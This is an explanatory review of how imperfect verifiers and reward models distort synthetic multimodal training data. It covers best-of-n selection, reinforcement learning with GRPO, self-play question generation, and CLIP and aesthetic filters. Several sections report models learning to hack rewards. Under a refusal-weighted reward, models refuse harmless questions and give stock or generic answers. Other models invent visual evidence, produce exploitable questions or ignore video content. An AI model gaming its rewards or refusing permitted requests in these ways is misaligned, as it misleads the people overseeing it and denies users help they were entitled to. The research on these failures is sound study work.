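The outcome changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, a candidate can reach a score of 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with average quality and an error of 10. If both quantities are normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. But if the probability density of large errors is inversely proportional to the cube of their size, the second combination is more than 30,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score is mainly a sign of a very large error.

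In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a filter that keeps every sample scoring above a cut-off. They prove that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the cut-off eventually brings the average quality of accepted samples back to that of the whole pool. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted samples instead grows without bound as the cut-off rises. Best-of-n with a large n should behave in much the same way, because it acts like a cut-off that about one candidate in n exceeds.

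Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two text-only reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but overall the tails appeared light. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it, because the tests measured only scores. A judge that rates captions from 1 to 10 can't make an unlimited error, but it can still give a 10 to many wrong captions.

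The theorem's other assumption, that error is independent of quality, is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to be violated in practice. An extra detail in a caption may raise the verifier's score and also give the generator another chance to be wrong. For normally distributed quality and error with zero means, the rule then becomes

E[Q | S = s] = s × (Var(Q) + Cov(Q, E)) / Var(S)

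Here Cov(Q, E) is the covariance, which is negative if worse candidates tend to receive more favourable errors. Suppose the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality. The score again has a variance of 2, so the best of 16 still scores about 2.5, but its true quality is about −0.6, which is worse than a random candidate. This can happen without a heavy tail, and the scores alone don't distinguish this case from the one with independent errors.

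### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a text-only reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote up to 60,000 responses per prompt, a small reward model picked the one it rated highest, and the oracle scored that response.

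As n grew, the oracle's score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve as

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

R is the gain in the oracle's score, and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the generator's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. R peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more candidates make the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict the results for 60,000. Selection gave better results when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons.

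Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must follow other distributions or that something besides random noise was involved.

The distance d grows slowly with n, from about 1.4 at n = 16 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. A pipeline that chooses among 16 captions therefore applies much less selection pressure than one at the largest n, and may never reach the peak of these curves.

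Later theory supports the idea that n has a best value. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that with an imperfect reward model, n should be large enough for the sample to include good responses but not so large that selection overfits the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which selection distorts the output without improving it.

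The amount of data used to train the reward model also limits how much selection can achieve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter oracle and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is d², the squared distance in Gao's formula. Once K exceeds log M, generating more candidates brings no further gain, and only more comparisons help. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 17%. These experiments were also text-only.

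### Selecting captions and answers with multimodal reward models

Li, Fan and colleagues tested several reward models on 16 candidate captions per photograph. Each was a single linear layer trained on the internal states of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. They differed mainly in their training pairs. The table shows the share of chosen captions that mention an object that isn't in the photograph, averaged over two sets of 500 prompts and two generators.

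| How the caption was chosen | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.1% |
| Reward model trained to prefer human captions to the generator's | 42.3% |
| Reward model trained to prefer captions to altered versions | 39.7% |
| Reward model trained on checked outputs of the generator | 32.1% |
| Oracle that checks for absent objects | 7.7% |

The reward model trained on human and generated captions did worse than random choice in all four tests. It had learned to distinguish human writing from a model's, which doesn't help when a model wrote every candidate. Choosing the caption that looked most human led to more invented objects.

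The reward model trained on altered captions ranked an original above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, yet it couldn't find the most truthful of 16 real captions. Real captions don't differ by a planted error, so accuracy on such pairs is a poor guide to how well a model selects among them. A reward model trained on the generator's own successes and failures worked better, even though it scored lower on VL-RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (61.5%, against 67.9% for a reward model trained on altered captions). The same automatic check for absent objects supplied some of its training labels and scored the results, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

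A second experiment shows how much selecting answers by length alone can reduce accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B write 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs. Picking one of the 16 at random gave a correct answer 64.8% of the time, the same as the single answer the model gives without random sampling. Picking with a reward model raised accuracy to 77.6%, and always picking the shortest answer lowered it to 44.8%. No real pipeline would use such a rule alone, but the result shows what happens if a verifier mostly rewards short answers when the correct ones tend to be longer.

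A more capable VLM isn't necessarily a better verifier. *ViLBench* (2025) used seven VLMs to choose among answers to visual questions and found that the models that were better at the tasks themselves did not reliably choose better answers.

### Mistakes that a second judge also misses

Selection can also make the remaining mistakes harder for other verifiers to catch. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 16 images for each of 398 prompts. Bhatnagar then asked a VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, whether each image matched its prompt, and kept the image with the highest probability of "yes" for each prompt. Human judges rated 70.4% of the selected images correct.

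A different VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, also judged the images. It accepted 95.0% of the correct winners but also 34.7% of the wrong ones. Bhatnagar compared this with single images from a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning, of which Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 95.0% of the correct images but only 18.8% of the wrong ones. Bhatnagar's explanation is that a VLM had chosen each wrong winner over 15 other images, so its faults tend to be ones that VLMs overlook. The comparison is imperfect because the two generators may make different mistakes, but two other VLM judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong winners in the same way.

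If Qwen3-VL-8B served as a second filter, it would keep about 307 of the 398 winners, and the share that are wrong would fall from 29.6% to about 13%. But a developer using the false acceptance rate from the unselected images would have predicted about 8%. A judge based on object detection accepted only 13.6% of the wrong winners, but it also rejected 21% of the correct ones. These results concern synthetic images and their prompts, and Bhatnagar didn't train a VLM on them.

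### When selection still helps

Selection isn't harmful in general. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, so the harm comes from errors in the ranking. Small or light-tailed errors that are independent of quality reduce the gain from selection without reversing it. In Bhatnagar's experiment, when an image had to satisfy both automatic judges to count as correct, a single image was correct for 41.2% of prompts. The VLM's choice from 16 images was correct for 58.8%, and its choice from 32 for 60.3%. Accuracy was still rising at 32 images, but only slightly. A perfect verifier would have reached 75.6% with 16 images.

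The generator must also produce candidates that differ in quality. If Var(Q) is close to zero, a high score reflects almost entirely error, even if the verifier is good on other material. Some of Bhatnagar's prompts specified the position of one object relative to another, such as to its left. People who looked through eight images per prompt found a correct one for only 51.9% of these prompts, so for many of them even a perfect verifier would have had no correct image to choose.

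An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm in best-of-n selection. If a verifier scores all captions of charts two points too low, the best caption of each chart is still selected. But with a single cut-off for the whole dataset, the same error could remove most of the charts. Kasoura and colleagues used such a cut-off, and their collection ended up with few charts.

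## What happens when the generator is trained on the verifier's scores?

Training the generator on the verifier's scores changes what it writes, whereas selection only chooses among the candidates it already writes. Mistakes that the verifier accepts can therefore become more common with each update. The tuned model often produces the next batch of training data, and the same verifier may then filter that batch and miss the same mistakes again.

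Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning. For each input, the model writes a group of responses and each one receives a score r. The method turns the scores into advantages:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four captions for the photograph of the kitchen table. The verifier gives 1 to a correct caption and to one that adds biscuits that aren't in the photograph, and 0 to a clumsy wrong caption and to a correct one in an unusual format. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update therefore promotes the caption with the invented biscuits as strongly as the correct caption that scored 1, and it suppresses the correct caption in the unusual format as strongly as the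 wrong one.

### Rewards that a model can satisfy by refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on 2,439 examples, then with GRPO on 649. The oracle was a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B. It received the image, question, risk label, reference response and model's response, and decided whether the model's response was reward hacking. Its instructions give as examples needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers that ignore the image.

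The simplest reward, R1, depends almost entirely on whether the model refuses:

| Question | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

R1 uses the risk label, but the model has to estimate the risk from the image and question. If a question is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, refusing scores 6p − 3(1 − p) points more than answering on average. This is positive whenever p exceeds one third, so a model that maximises R1 will refuse many questions that are probably harmless. If the model answers, R1 gives a wrong answer the same score as a correct one of the same length.

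R2 still doesn't use the image, but it gives less weight to refusals and adds 3√c points, where c is the share of the reference response's words that appear in the model's response. A response with a quarter of those words gains 1.5 points. A stock refusal shares few words with a real answer, so a model now loses much more reward by refusing a harmless question.

Both rewards are fixed formulas, while the verifiers in most data pipelines are learned. GRPO uses only the score, so it can exploit errors in either kind of verifier, but these results don't show how large a typical VLM judge's errors are.

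The Reward Hacking Rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the oracle labels as hacking. R3, in the last column, adds a keyword check of visual evidence.

| Model size | R1 | R2 | R3 with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained on R2. Some of the hacked responses may have been just as bad before reinforcement learning, so the oracle also rated each model's responses from before and after training on a scale from 0 to 10. Under R1, training lowered the average rating by 0.98 points for the smallest model and by 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses got worse. Under R2, the average rose at every size, by between 0.01 and 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the largest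 model's responses still got worse.

### When higher scores go to worse responses

Yao and colleagues introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate to connect failures to the reward. It is the share of responses that are reward hacking among those that score higher after reinforcement learning than the model's earlier response to the same question.

Suppose a model responds to 100 questions and 40 of its responses are hacking, so the Reward Hacking Rate is 40%. If 50 of the responses receive a higher reward than their predecessors, and 25 of those 50 are hacking, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 50%. Only 15 of the other 50 responses (30%) are hacking, so the increases in reward went disproportionately to failures.

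Yao and colleagues found such an excess for both R1 and R2 at 2 and 32 billion parameters, and concluded that reinforcement learning creates failures. The metric alone doesn't prove this, because it doesn't measure whether the earlier response was also a failure. The drop in ratings under R1 is better evidence that training made responses worse.

To collect improvements, a developer might keep only the responses that score higher than the old model's. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the share of failures in the resulting dataset, and the excess is how much filtering raises that share. In the example, filtering would raise it from 40% to 50%, so the developer would do better to keep every response.

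When Yao and colleagues added questions with an unclear risk level to the training and test sets, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under R1 and from 25.5% to 30.6% under R2. They attribute the rise to flaws in the rewards at the boundary between safe and risky questions. That explanation fits R1, which gives a higher reward for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it. But R2 gives a higher reward for answering, and its rate rose nearly as much, so part of the increase may come from the added questions making the test harder.

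### Evidence checks based on keywords and on a judge

R2 never uses the image, so adding visual evidence to the reward should help. For R3, a VLM listed the visible objects, people, scenes, attributes and actions in each training image. The lists averaged about 19 entries. The reward then added up to 0.75 points for mentioning listed items and subtracted points for content words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference response.

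A response can earn the bonus by naming things in the picture without using them to answer the question. Naming five of 19 items earns about 0.38 points. The penalty can also apply to a correct response that says "cup" where the list and the reference say "mug". R3 had a higher hacking rate than R2 at all four model sizes. For the smallest model, the rise from 25.5% to 27.7% is only seven of the 320 test responses, so the consistent increase across sizes is more convincing than the difference at any one size.

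For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge that received the image. The judge classed each response as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded, which added 1, 0.25 or −1 to the reward. The hacking rate was 10.0% without this check and 8.5% with it. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than the verifier. One uses safety questions and the other uses charts, where hacking was already less common. In the chart experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the oracle and the judge that supplied the training reward. Training may therefore have taught the model to produce responses that this judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. All the trained models also belong to the oracle's family, so the oracle could score them too generously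 if it has the same family preference that Koyama and colleagues found in some captioning models. A human check of the chart responses would help distinguish better grounding from closer agreement with the judge.

The chart experiments also tested a reward for format alone, under which reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. Even a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a good training example. In one case, the model gave the right value for a chart but invented the visual evidence for it. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this response, and a model trained on it would learn from the false explanation.

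### How fast different algorithms find an exploit

The training algorithm can affect how quickly a model learns to exploit a reward. Yao and colleagues tested this with an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with deductions for long responses. They compared GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group from each response's score, and DAPO, which changes how far a single update can move the model.

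| Algorithm | Hacking rate across models of 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues think that GRPO dilutes extreme scores by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the exact sentence and scores 5, while the rest score −1. Its advantage is 6 under RLOO but about 2.6 under GRPO. A much larger bonus would raise the RLOO advantage further but leave the GRPO advantage at about 2.6. This slows the first steps towards the exploit without removing the incentive, and about half of GRPO's responses were still reward hacks. No real pipeline would use this reward, so the ranking may not hold for a judge whose errors are smaller and harder to find.

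### Correct answers without watching the video

A reward that scores answers accurately can still let a model ignore the visual input. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about videos, giving 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and measured how often its answer stayed the same. A high rate of unchanged answers suggests that the model relies on something other than the order, such as single frames or the wording of the question.

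The share was about 0.75 to 0.78 early in training, so the model already gave the same answer most of the time. It rose sharply between roughly steps 16 and 24, then levelled off at 0.91. In a second run with a different random seed, the share rose over the same steps.

Xu then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The results are averages over the later part of training, on questions held out from it:

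| Penalty λ | Answer unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

According to Xu, the penalty suppressed the shortcut and removed the accuracy that had depended on it. But with λ = 1, the penalty also rewards wrong answers more than correct ones on questions that don't depend on the order of events, such as one about the colour of a car. A correct, well-formatted answer that survives shuffling scores 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1.

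The table suggests that this happened to some extent. Subtracting the last column from accuracy gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly on the original video but answered differently after shuffling. This share rose from 4% without the penalty to 17% with λ = 2, while the share where the original answer was wrong and changed after shuffling rose from 5% to 35%. The penalty made answers depend more on frame order, but most of the increase was on questions the model had answered incorrectly.

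The penalty's effect also depended on when it was introduced. Xu applied it with λ = 1 for 50 steps, starting from different points in the unpenalised run. The share of unchanged answers ended at 0.60 when the penalty started before the sharp rise, but stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when it started after the model had settled into the shortcut. These results come from one model and one kind of penalty, but they suggest that the problem may be harder to reverse if a developer waits until it is clear.

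### Image generators and combined rewards

Synthetic datasets also contain generated images, and the generators can learn to exploit their verifiers. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on three rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, mainly rewards attractive images. The generator learned to produce vivid, oversaturated colours, while its images matched their prompts less well.
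- Grounding DINO, an object detector, rewards images in which it finds the requested objects. The generator learned to produce simple scenes centred on those objects, and scores for visual appeal fell.
- ORM, a fine-tuned VLM, rewards a match between image and prompt. It had much the same effect as the object detector.

All three also led to images with structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether existing rewards could detect such faults. For each prompt, they paired an image that people had marked as fault-free with one that had faults, and recorded which image scored higher.

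| Reward | Faultless image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

ImageReward, which Wijaya and colleagues used to choose the images for *Synth-Align*, did best of the five, but it still scored the faulty image higher in almost a third of the pairs. A VLM trained on faulty images, with the prompts as captions, could learn that distorted objects are normal examples of what the captions name.

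Combining rewards helps when one detects an error that the other misses. An object detector such as Grounding DINO can lower the score of a beautiful image that lacks the requested bird. But Grounding DINO gave the same score to both images in 143 of the 202 pairs, and HPS's accuracy was close to chance, so their sum does little to discourage structural faults. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on both rewards, its scores improved more evenly, but the images remained oversaturated and faulty.

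The combination did help on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images. These are the results for the version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
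| Both, plus ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made images prettier but less realistic and less faithful to their prompts. Pairing HPS with a second verifier raised all three ratings. ArtifactReward, a VLM judge that Hong and colleagues prompted to look for visual faults, raised realism further but lowered aesthetics. What an added verifier detects therefore matters more than the number of verifiers. However, GPT-4o may share some of the verifiers' weaknesses. For the 1-billion-parameter generator, it rated images higher on all three measures after training on HPS alone.

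Stopping early is another common defence. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this halts training before the images collapse but does not remove the cause of the exploitation.

### Models that write their own questions

In self-play, a generator's exploits go directly into the training data. One copy of a VLM, the questioner, writes questions about unlabelled images, and another copy, the solver, learns to answer them. No one supplies correct answers, so the solver answers each question several times and its most common answer becomes the label. This majority vote serves as the verifier.

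He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, reward the questioner for questions near the limit of the solver's ability. If c is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the main part of the reward is

1 − |2c − 1|

A question that always gets the same answer earns 0, and one with c = 0.5 earns the maximum of 1. The system subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions and then trains the solver on questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75.

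The weakness is that solvers also disagree about questions the image can't answer. Suppose the questioner asks what brand a laptop is when its logo is out of view. If half the attempts name one brand and the rest name others, the question earns the full reward and enters the training set with the most common guess as the correct answer. *EvoLMM* (2025), a similar system that measures disagreement by entropy, acknowledges that ambiguous or poorly grounded questions also produce high entropy.

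*V-Zero* (2026) claims that its reward naturally prevents such hacking, because nonsensical questions lead to inconsistent answers, which lower c and therefore the reward. This works when the answers scatter widely, but it offers little protection against a question with two plausible guesses, which can still bring c close to 0.5.

Label quality falls over time. He and colleagues used another model to estimate that 72% of *VisPlay*'s majority labels were correct in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third. They attribute the decline to harder questions, but it could also reflect more unanswerable ones, and they acknowledge that they have no definitive way to verify the generated data. Over the same rounds, the solver's accuracy on the first set of questions rose from 44.0% to 49.0%, so it still learned something from the imperfect labels.

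In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check the answers to 500 generated questions. Of the labels each method kept, 24% were wrong under majority voting and 18% under a model judge. In one example, three of five attempts count two mugs in a picture of one, so training rewards the wrong count and penalises the right one. Such errors are most likely on the questions that *VisPlay* rewards most, because a majority vote is least reliable when the solver is unsure.

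This may be why some self-play systems improve so little. In Heakl and colleagues' tests on ten benchmarks, *VisPlay* changed the average score of Qwen3-VL by +0.26, −0.23 and +0.21 points at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their own system, which computes answers with fixed programs, gained 2.3 to 3.2 points. Earlier tests by He and colleagues showed much larger gains for *VisPlay*, such as a rise from 40.4 to 48.6 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they used an older model and other benchmarks.

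The clearest measurement of exploitation and its effects is in *RISE*, by Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by self-play, with and without a supervisor. The supervisor was the solver itself, prompted to judge whether a question was valid and whether the majority answer was correct. Without the supervisor, the share of questions that were valid and correctly labelled fell steadily to less than 10%. Without a separate bonus for neglected skills, the questions also narrowed towards a few types that easily earned high rewards, such as mathematics and counting.

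The untrained model averaged 48.17 on the seven benchmarks used to measure the effect on the solver. The questioner and solver took turns every five updates in the fast versions and every 20 in the slow version.

| Updates | Slow, no supervisor | Fast, no supervisor | Fast, with supervisor | Fast, with supervisor and skill bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.58 | 50.43 | 50.64 | 51.20 |
| 40 | 50.32 | 50.42 | 51.65 | 51.74 |
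| 60 | 49.96 | 44.85 | 51.71 | 52.26 |

The fast version without a supervisor performed above its starting level after 40 updates but well below it after 60. Its score on MathVerse, a benchmark of visual mathematics, fell from 42.4 to 33.8 over the last 20 updates. More questions about mathematics evidently didn't help when so many were invalid or had the wrong answer. The slow version didn't collapse, perhaps because its questioner adapted to the solver less often.

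This is unusually direct evidence that a poorly checked generator can produce data that makes a VLM worse. But the supervisor both contributed to the questioner's reward and removed bad questions before the solver trained on them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of less exploitation from that of better filtering. On its own, the reward can still favor invalid questions. A question earns up to 0.5 points for difficulty and another 0.2 if it is valid. Before any bonus for skills, an invalid question that splits the solver's answers evenly therefore earns 0.5 points, while a valid one with a difficulty score of 0.25 earns 0.45.

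*Questioning the Questions* (2026), a self-play system for text-only mathematics, uses a stricter rule. The solver can mark a question as invalid, and if more than half its attempts do so, the questioner receives a negative reward however difficult the question is. An invalid question can then benefit the questioner only if the solver fails to recognise it as invalid.

Self-training doesn't always make questions worse. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) reports that several VLMs learned to write questions that depended more on the image and largely kept their ability to answer questions. The method trains each VLM to ask questions using supervision built from its own questions, without human labels or a separate reward model.

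## Which valid samples does a verifier throw away?

Most of the damage described so far came from faulty samples that a verifier accepted. But a verifier can also distort a dataset by rejecting valid samples of one kind more often than valid samples of another. Even if every accepted sample is correct, the kind rejected more often may be much rarer than it was in the generator's output.

### How unequal acceptance changes the mix

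Suppose a generator produces samples of kind x with density p(x), and the verifier accepts them with probability a(x). The density of the accepted data is

q(x) = p(x) × a(x) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate, the average of a(x) over everything the generator produces. A kind of sample keeps its share of the data only if its own acceptance rate equals Z.

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 valid captions, 900 of common scenes and 100 of rare ones. It accepts 90% of the common-scene captions and 45% of the rare-scene captions.

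| | Common scenes | Rare scenes | Rare share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| After one filter | 810 | 45 | 5.3% |
| After a second filter with the same rates | 729 | about 20 | 2.7% |

The first filter wrongly rejects 14.5% of valid samples overall, which a developer might accept, but it rejects 55% of valid rare scenes. Each filter halves the ratio of rare to common scenes, and further rounds of training and filtering can lower it further. The second filter has this effect only if it makes different mistakes from the first, since running the same deterministic verifier twice would remove nothing new.

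A stricter cut-off can make the imbalance much worse. If scores for common and rare scenes follow normal distributions with the same spread, these acceptance rates imply that rare scenes score about 1.4 standard deviations lower on average. Raising the cut-off until only 30% of common scenes pass would then let through 2.7% of rare scenes, and the rare scenes' share of the dataset would fall to about 1%.

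Such losses can defeat the purpose of generating data. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that developers often use synthetic data to add rare visual states, document layouts and numerical patterns. It also cites research in which a model's performance on a concept correlated closely with how often the concept appeared in its pretraining data.

### CLIP filters on scraped data

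The most detailed audits concern images scraped from the web. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied 12.8 million pairs of images and alt text (the description a website attaches to an image) from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of filtering training data. They scored each pair with CLIP and kept the top 30%, as DataComp's developers had done.

The filter strongly favoured English. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. By the formula above, the English share would rise to 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30, or about 57%, and only about 20% of the other captions would pass. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so a correct caption in another language can receive a low score. Pairs from Western websites also passed more often than pairs from elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, some of these gaps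 remained but were smaller.

Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software to label gender in about 11,000 images that each showed one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented. Among people under 20, however, images labelled female were more common and passed more often. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than those with other identity terms.

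Filtering didn't always amplify the largest group's share. Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had reported their own race. White faces made up about two-thirds of the images but passed the filter less often than Latino or Black faces.

These figures are pass rates, not false rejection rates, because nobody checked whether the rejected captions were correct. Alt text is often useless. On popular home pages, about 11% of images with alt text have only words such as "blank". If one group's images come more often from sites with poor alt text, even an unbiased filter should reject more of that group's images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't establish what caused the differences.

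Standard benchmarks may not reveal the loss. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that filtering web data with models such as CLIP, which developers do to improve performance, may reduce its cultural diversity. *No Filter* (2024) compared models trained on a billion quality-filtered image-caption pairs, drawn either from English captions alone or from worldwide data with translated captions. The model trained on worldwide data had 48.3% accuracy on Dollar Street, a set of household objects from many countries, while the English model had 46.1%. But on COCO, a standard test, the worldwide model retrieved the right caption for 52.8% of images and the English model for 56.7%. A developer who looked only at COCO would choose the English data. The experiment varied the original language of the data and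 not the quality filter, so it measures how such a loss would affect performance but doesn't show that a learned filter causes it.

### Images that contain their own captions

CLIP also gives high scores to images that contain words from their captions, such as book covers and posters. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a web dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs. Its creators had removed pairs with CLIP scores below 0.28. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images, and in 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words.

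Lin and colleagues then painted over the repeated words and scored the pairs again. The average score for images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over areas shaped like the text in other images lowered it only to 0.334, so damage to the picture explains little of the fall. The matching words added about 0.035 to the score on average, enough to lift many weak matches over a cut-off of 0.28. The effect varied, and some images scored higher without their text.

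This preference causes false rejections when a pipeline keeps a fixed share of its candidates. Each book cover that passes because of its lettering displaces an image without lettering that might have matched its caption just as well.

Removing every image that contains text would discard more images with useful visual content than images without it. For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 20.7% of them, text was the only part of the image that matched the caption. Another 28.9% contained text but also showed what the caption described, such as a wine bottle with the word "vintage" on its label.

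The method detects the text in each image, fills it in with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and uses CLIP to compare the altered image with the original caption. It drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs and trains on the original versions of the rest. The table gives results for one CLIP-style model and a pool of 64 million LAION pairs.

| Filter | Share kept | Accuracy on ImageNet |
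|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 100% | 20.4% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 50% | 20.1% |
| No text that matches the caption | 86% | 23.1% |
| Highest CLIP scores after masking text | 50% | 25.8% |

A second round of ordinary CLIP filtering didn't help, while masking the text first raised accuracy by more than five points. These results come from trained models, but the models classify images and don't write text. The best filter also depends on what the model is for. Maini and colleagues wanted a model to learn what objects look like, so they treated images with only text as harmful. A VLM that has to read receipts needs such images, so the same filter would discard valid training data for it.

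### An aesthetic quality classifier

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a model that scores how attractive an image is. Developers have used it to select training data for image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, and to evaluate generated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 of them scored at least 6.5, the minimum researchers commonly require for a high-quality image. At a lower cut-off of 6, 21% of the European paintings passed, compared with 0.1% of the Islamic art and none of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

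Part of the gap arises because the predictor favours realistic, two-dimensional art, while much of the museum's collection consists of physical artefacts. But it also rated kinds of painting very differently. In a second collection, WikiArt, 47% of cityscapes scored at least 6, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Poor captions can't explain these differences because the predictor scores only the image. There is no correct answer to how beautiful a picture is, so a low score isn't an error in the usual sense. It becomes a false rejection when a developer uses the score to decide which images are good enough to teach a model what things look like.

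The predictor's biases also differ from CLIP's. Images in the LAION-Aesthetics dataset had already passed a CLIP filter, so the dataset resembles the example with two filters in a row. Captions that mention women were more likely than average to belong to images scoring at least 6.5, and captions that mention men were less likely. Captions with LGBTQ+ terms did badly under both filters. Of the captions for about 625,000 images in the highest-scoring part, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 contained the word "gay", and none contained "non-binary".

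### How much of this applies to synthetic data?

Few audits of filtered synthetic multimodal datasets break down the valid samples lost by difficulty, style, language or layout. Rejection counts are easier to find, but they don't separate valid samples from faulty ones. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), the model that produced the samples also rated them from 1 to 3. Among samples based on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the model removed about 81% of those with generated images and 34% of those with real ones. The paper's explanation is that generating an image and its text together is harder than generating text alone. That is plausible, but a judge that was too strict about generated images would produce the same pattern.

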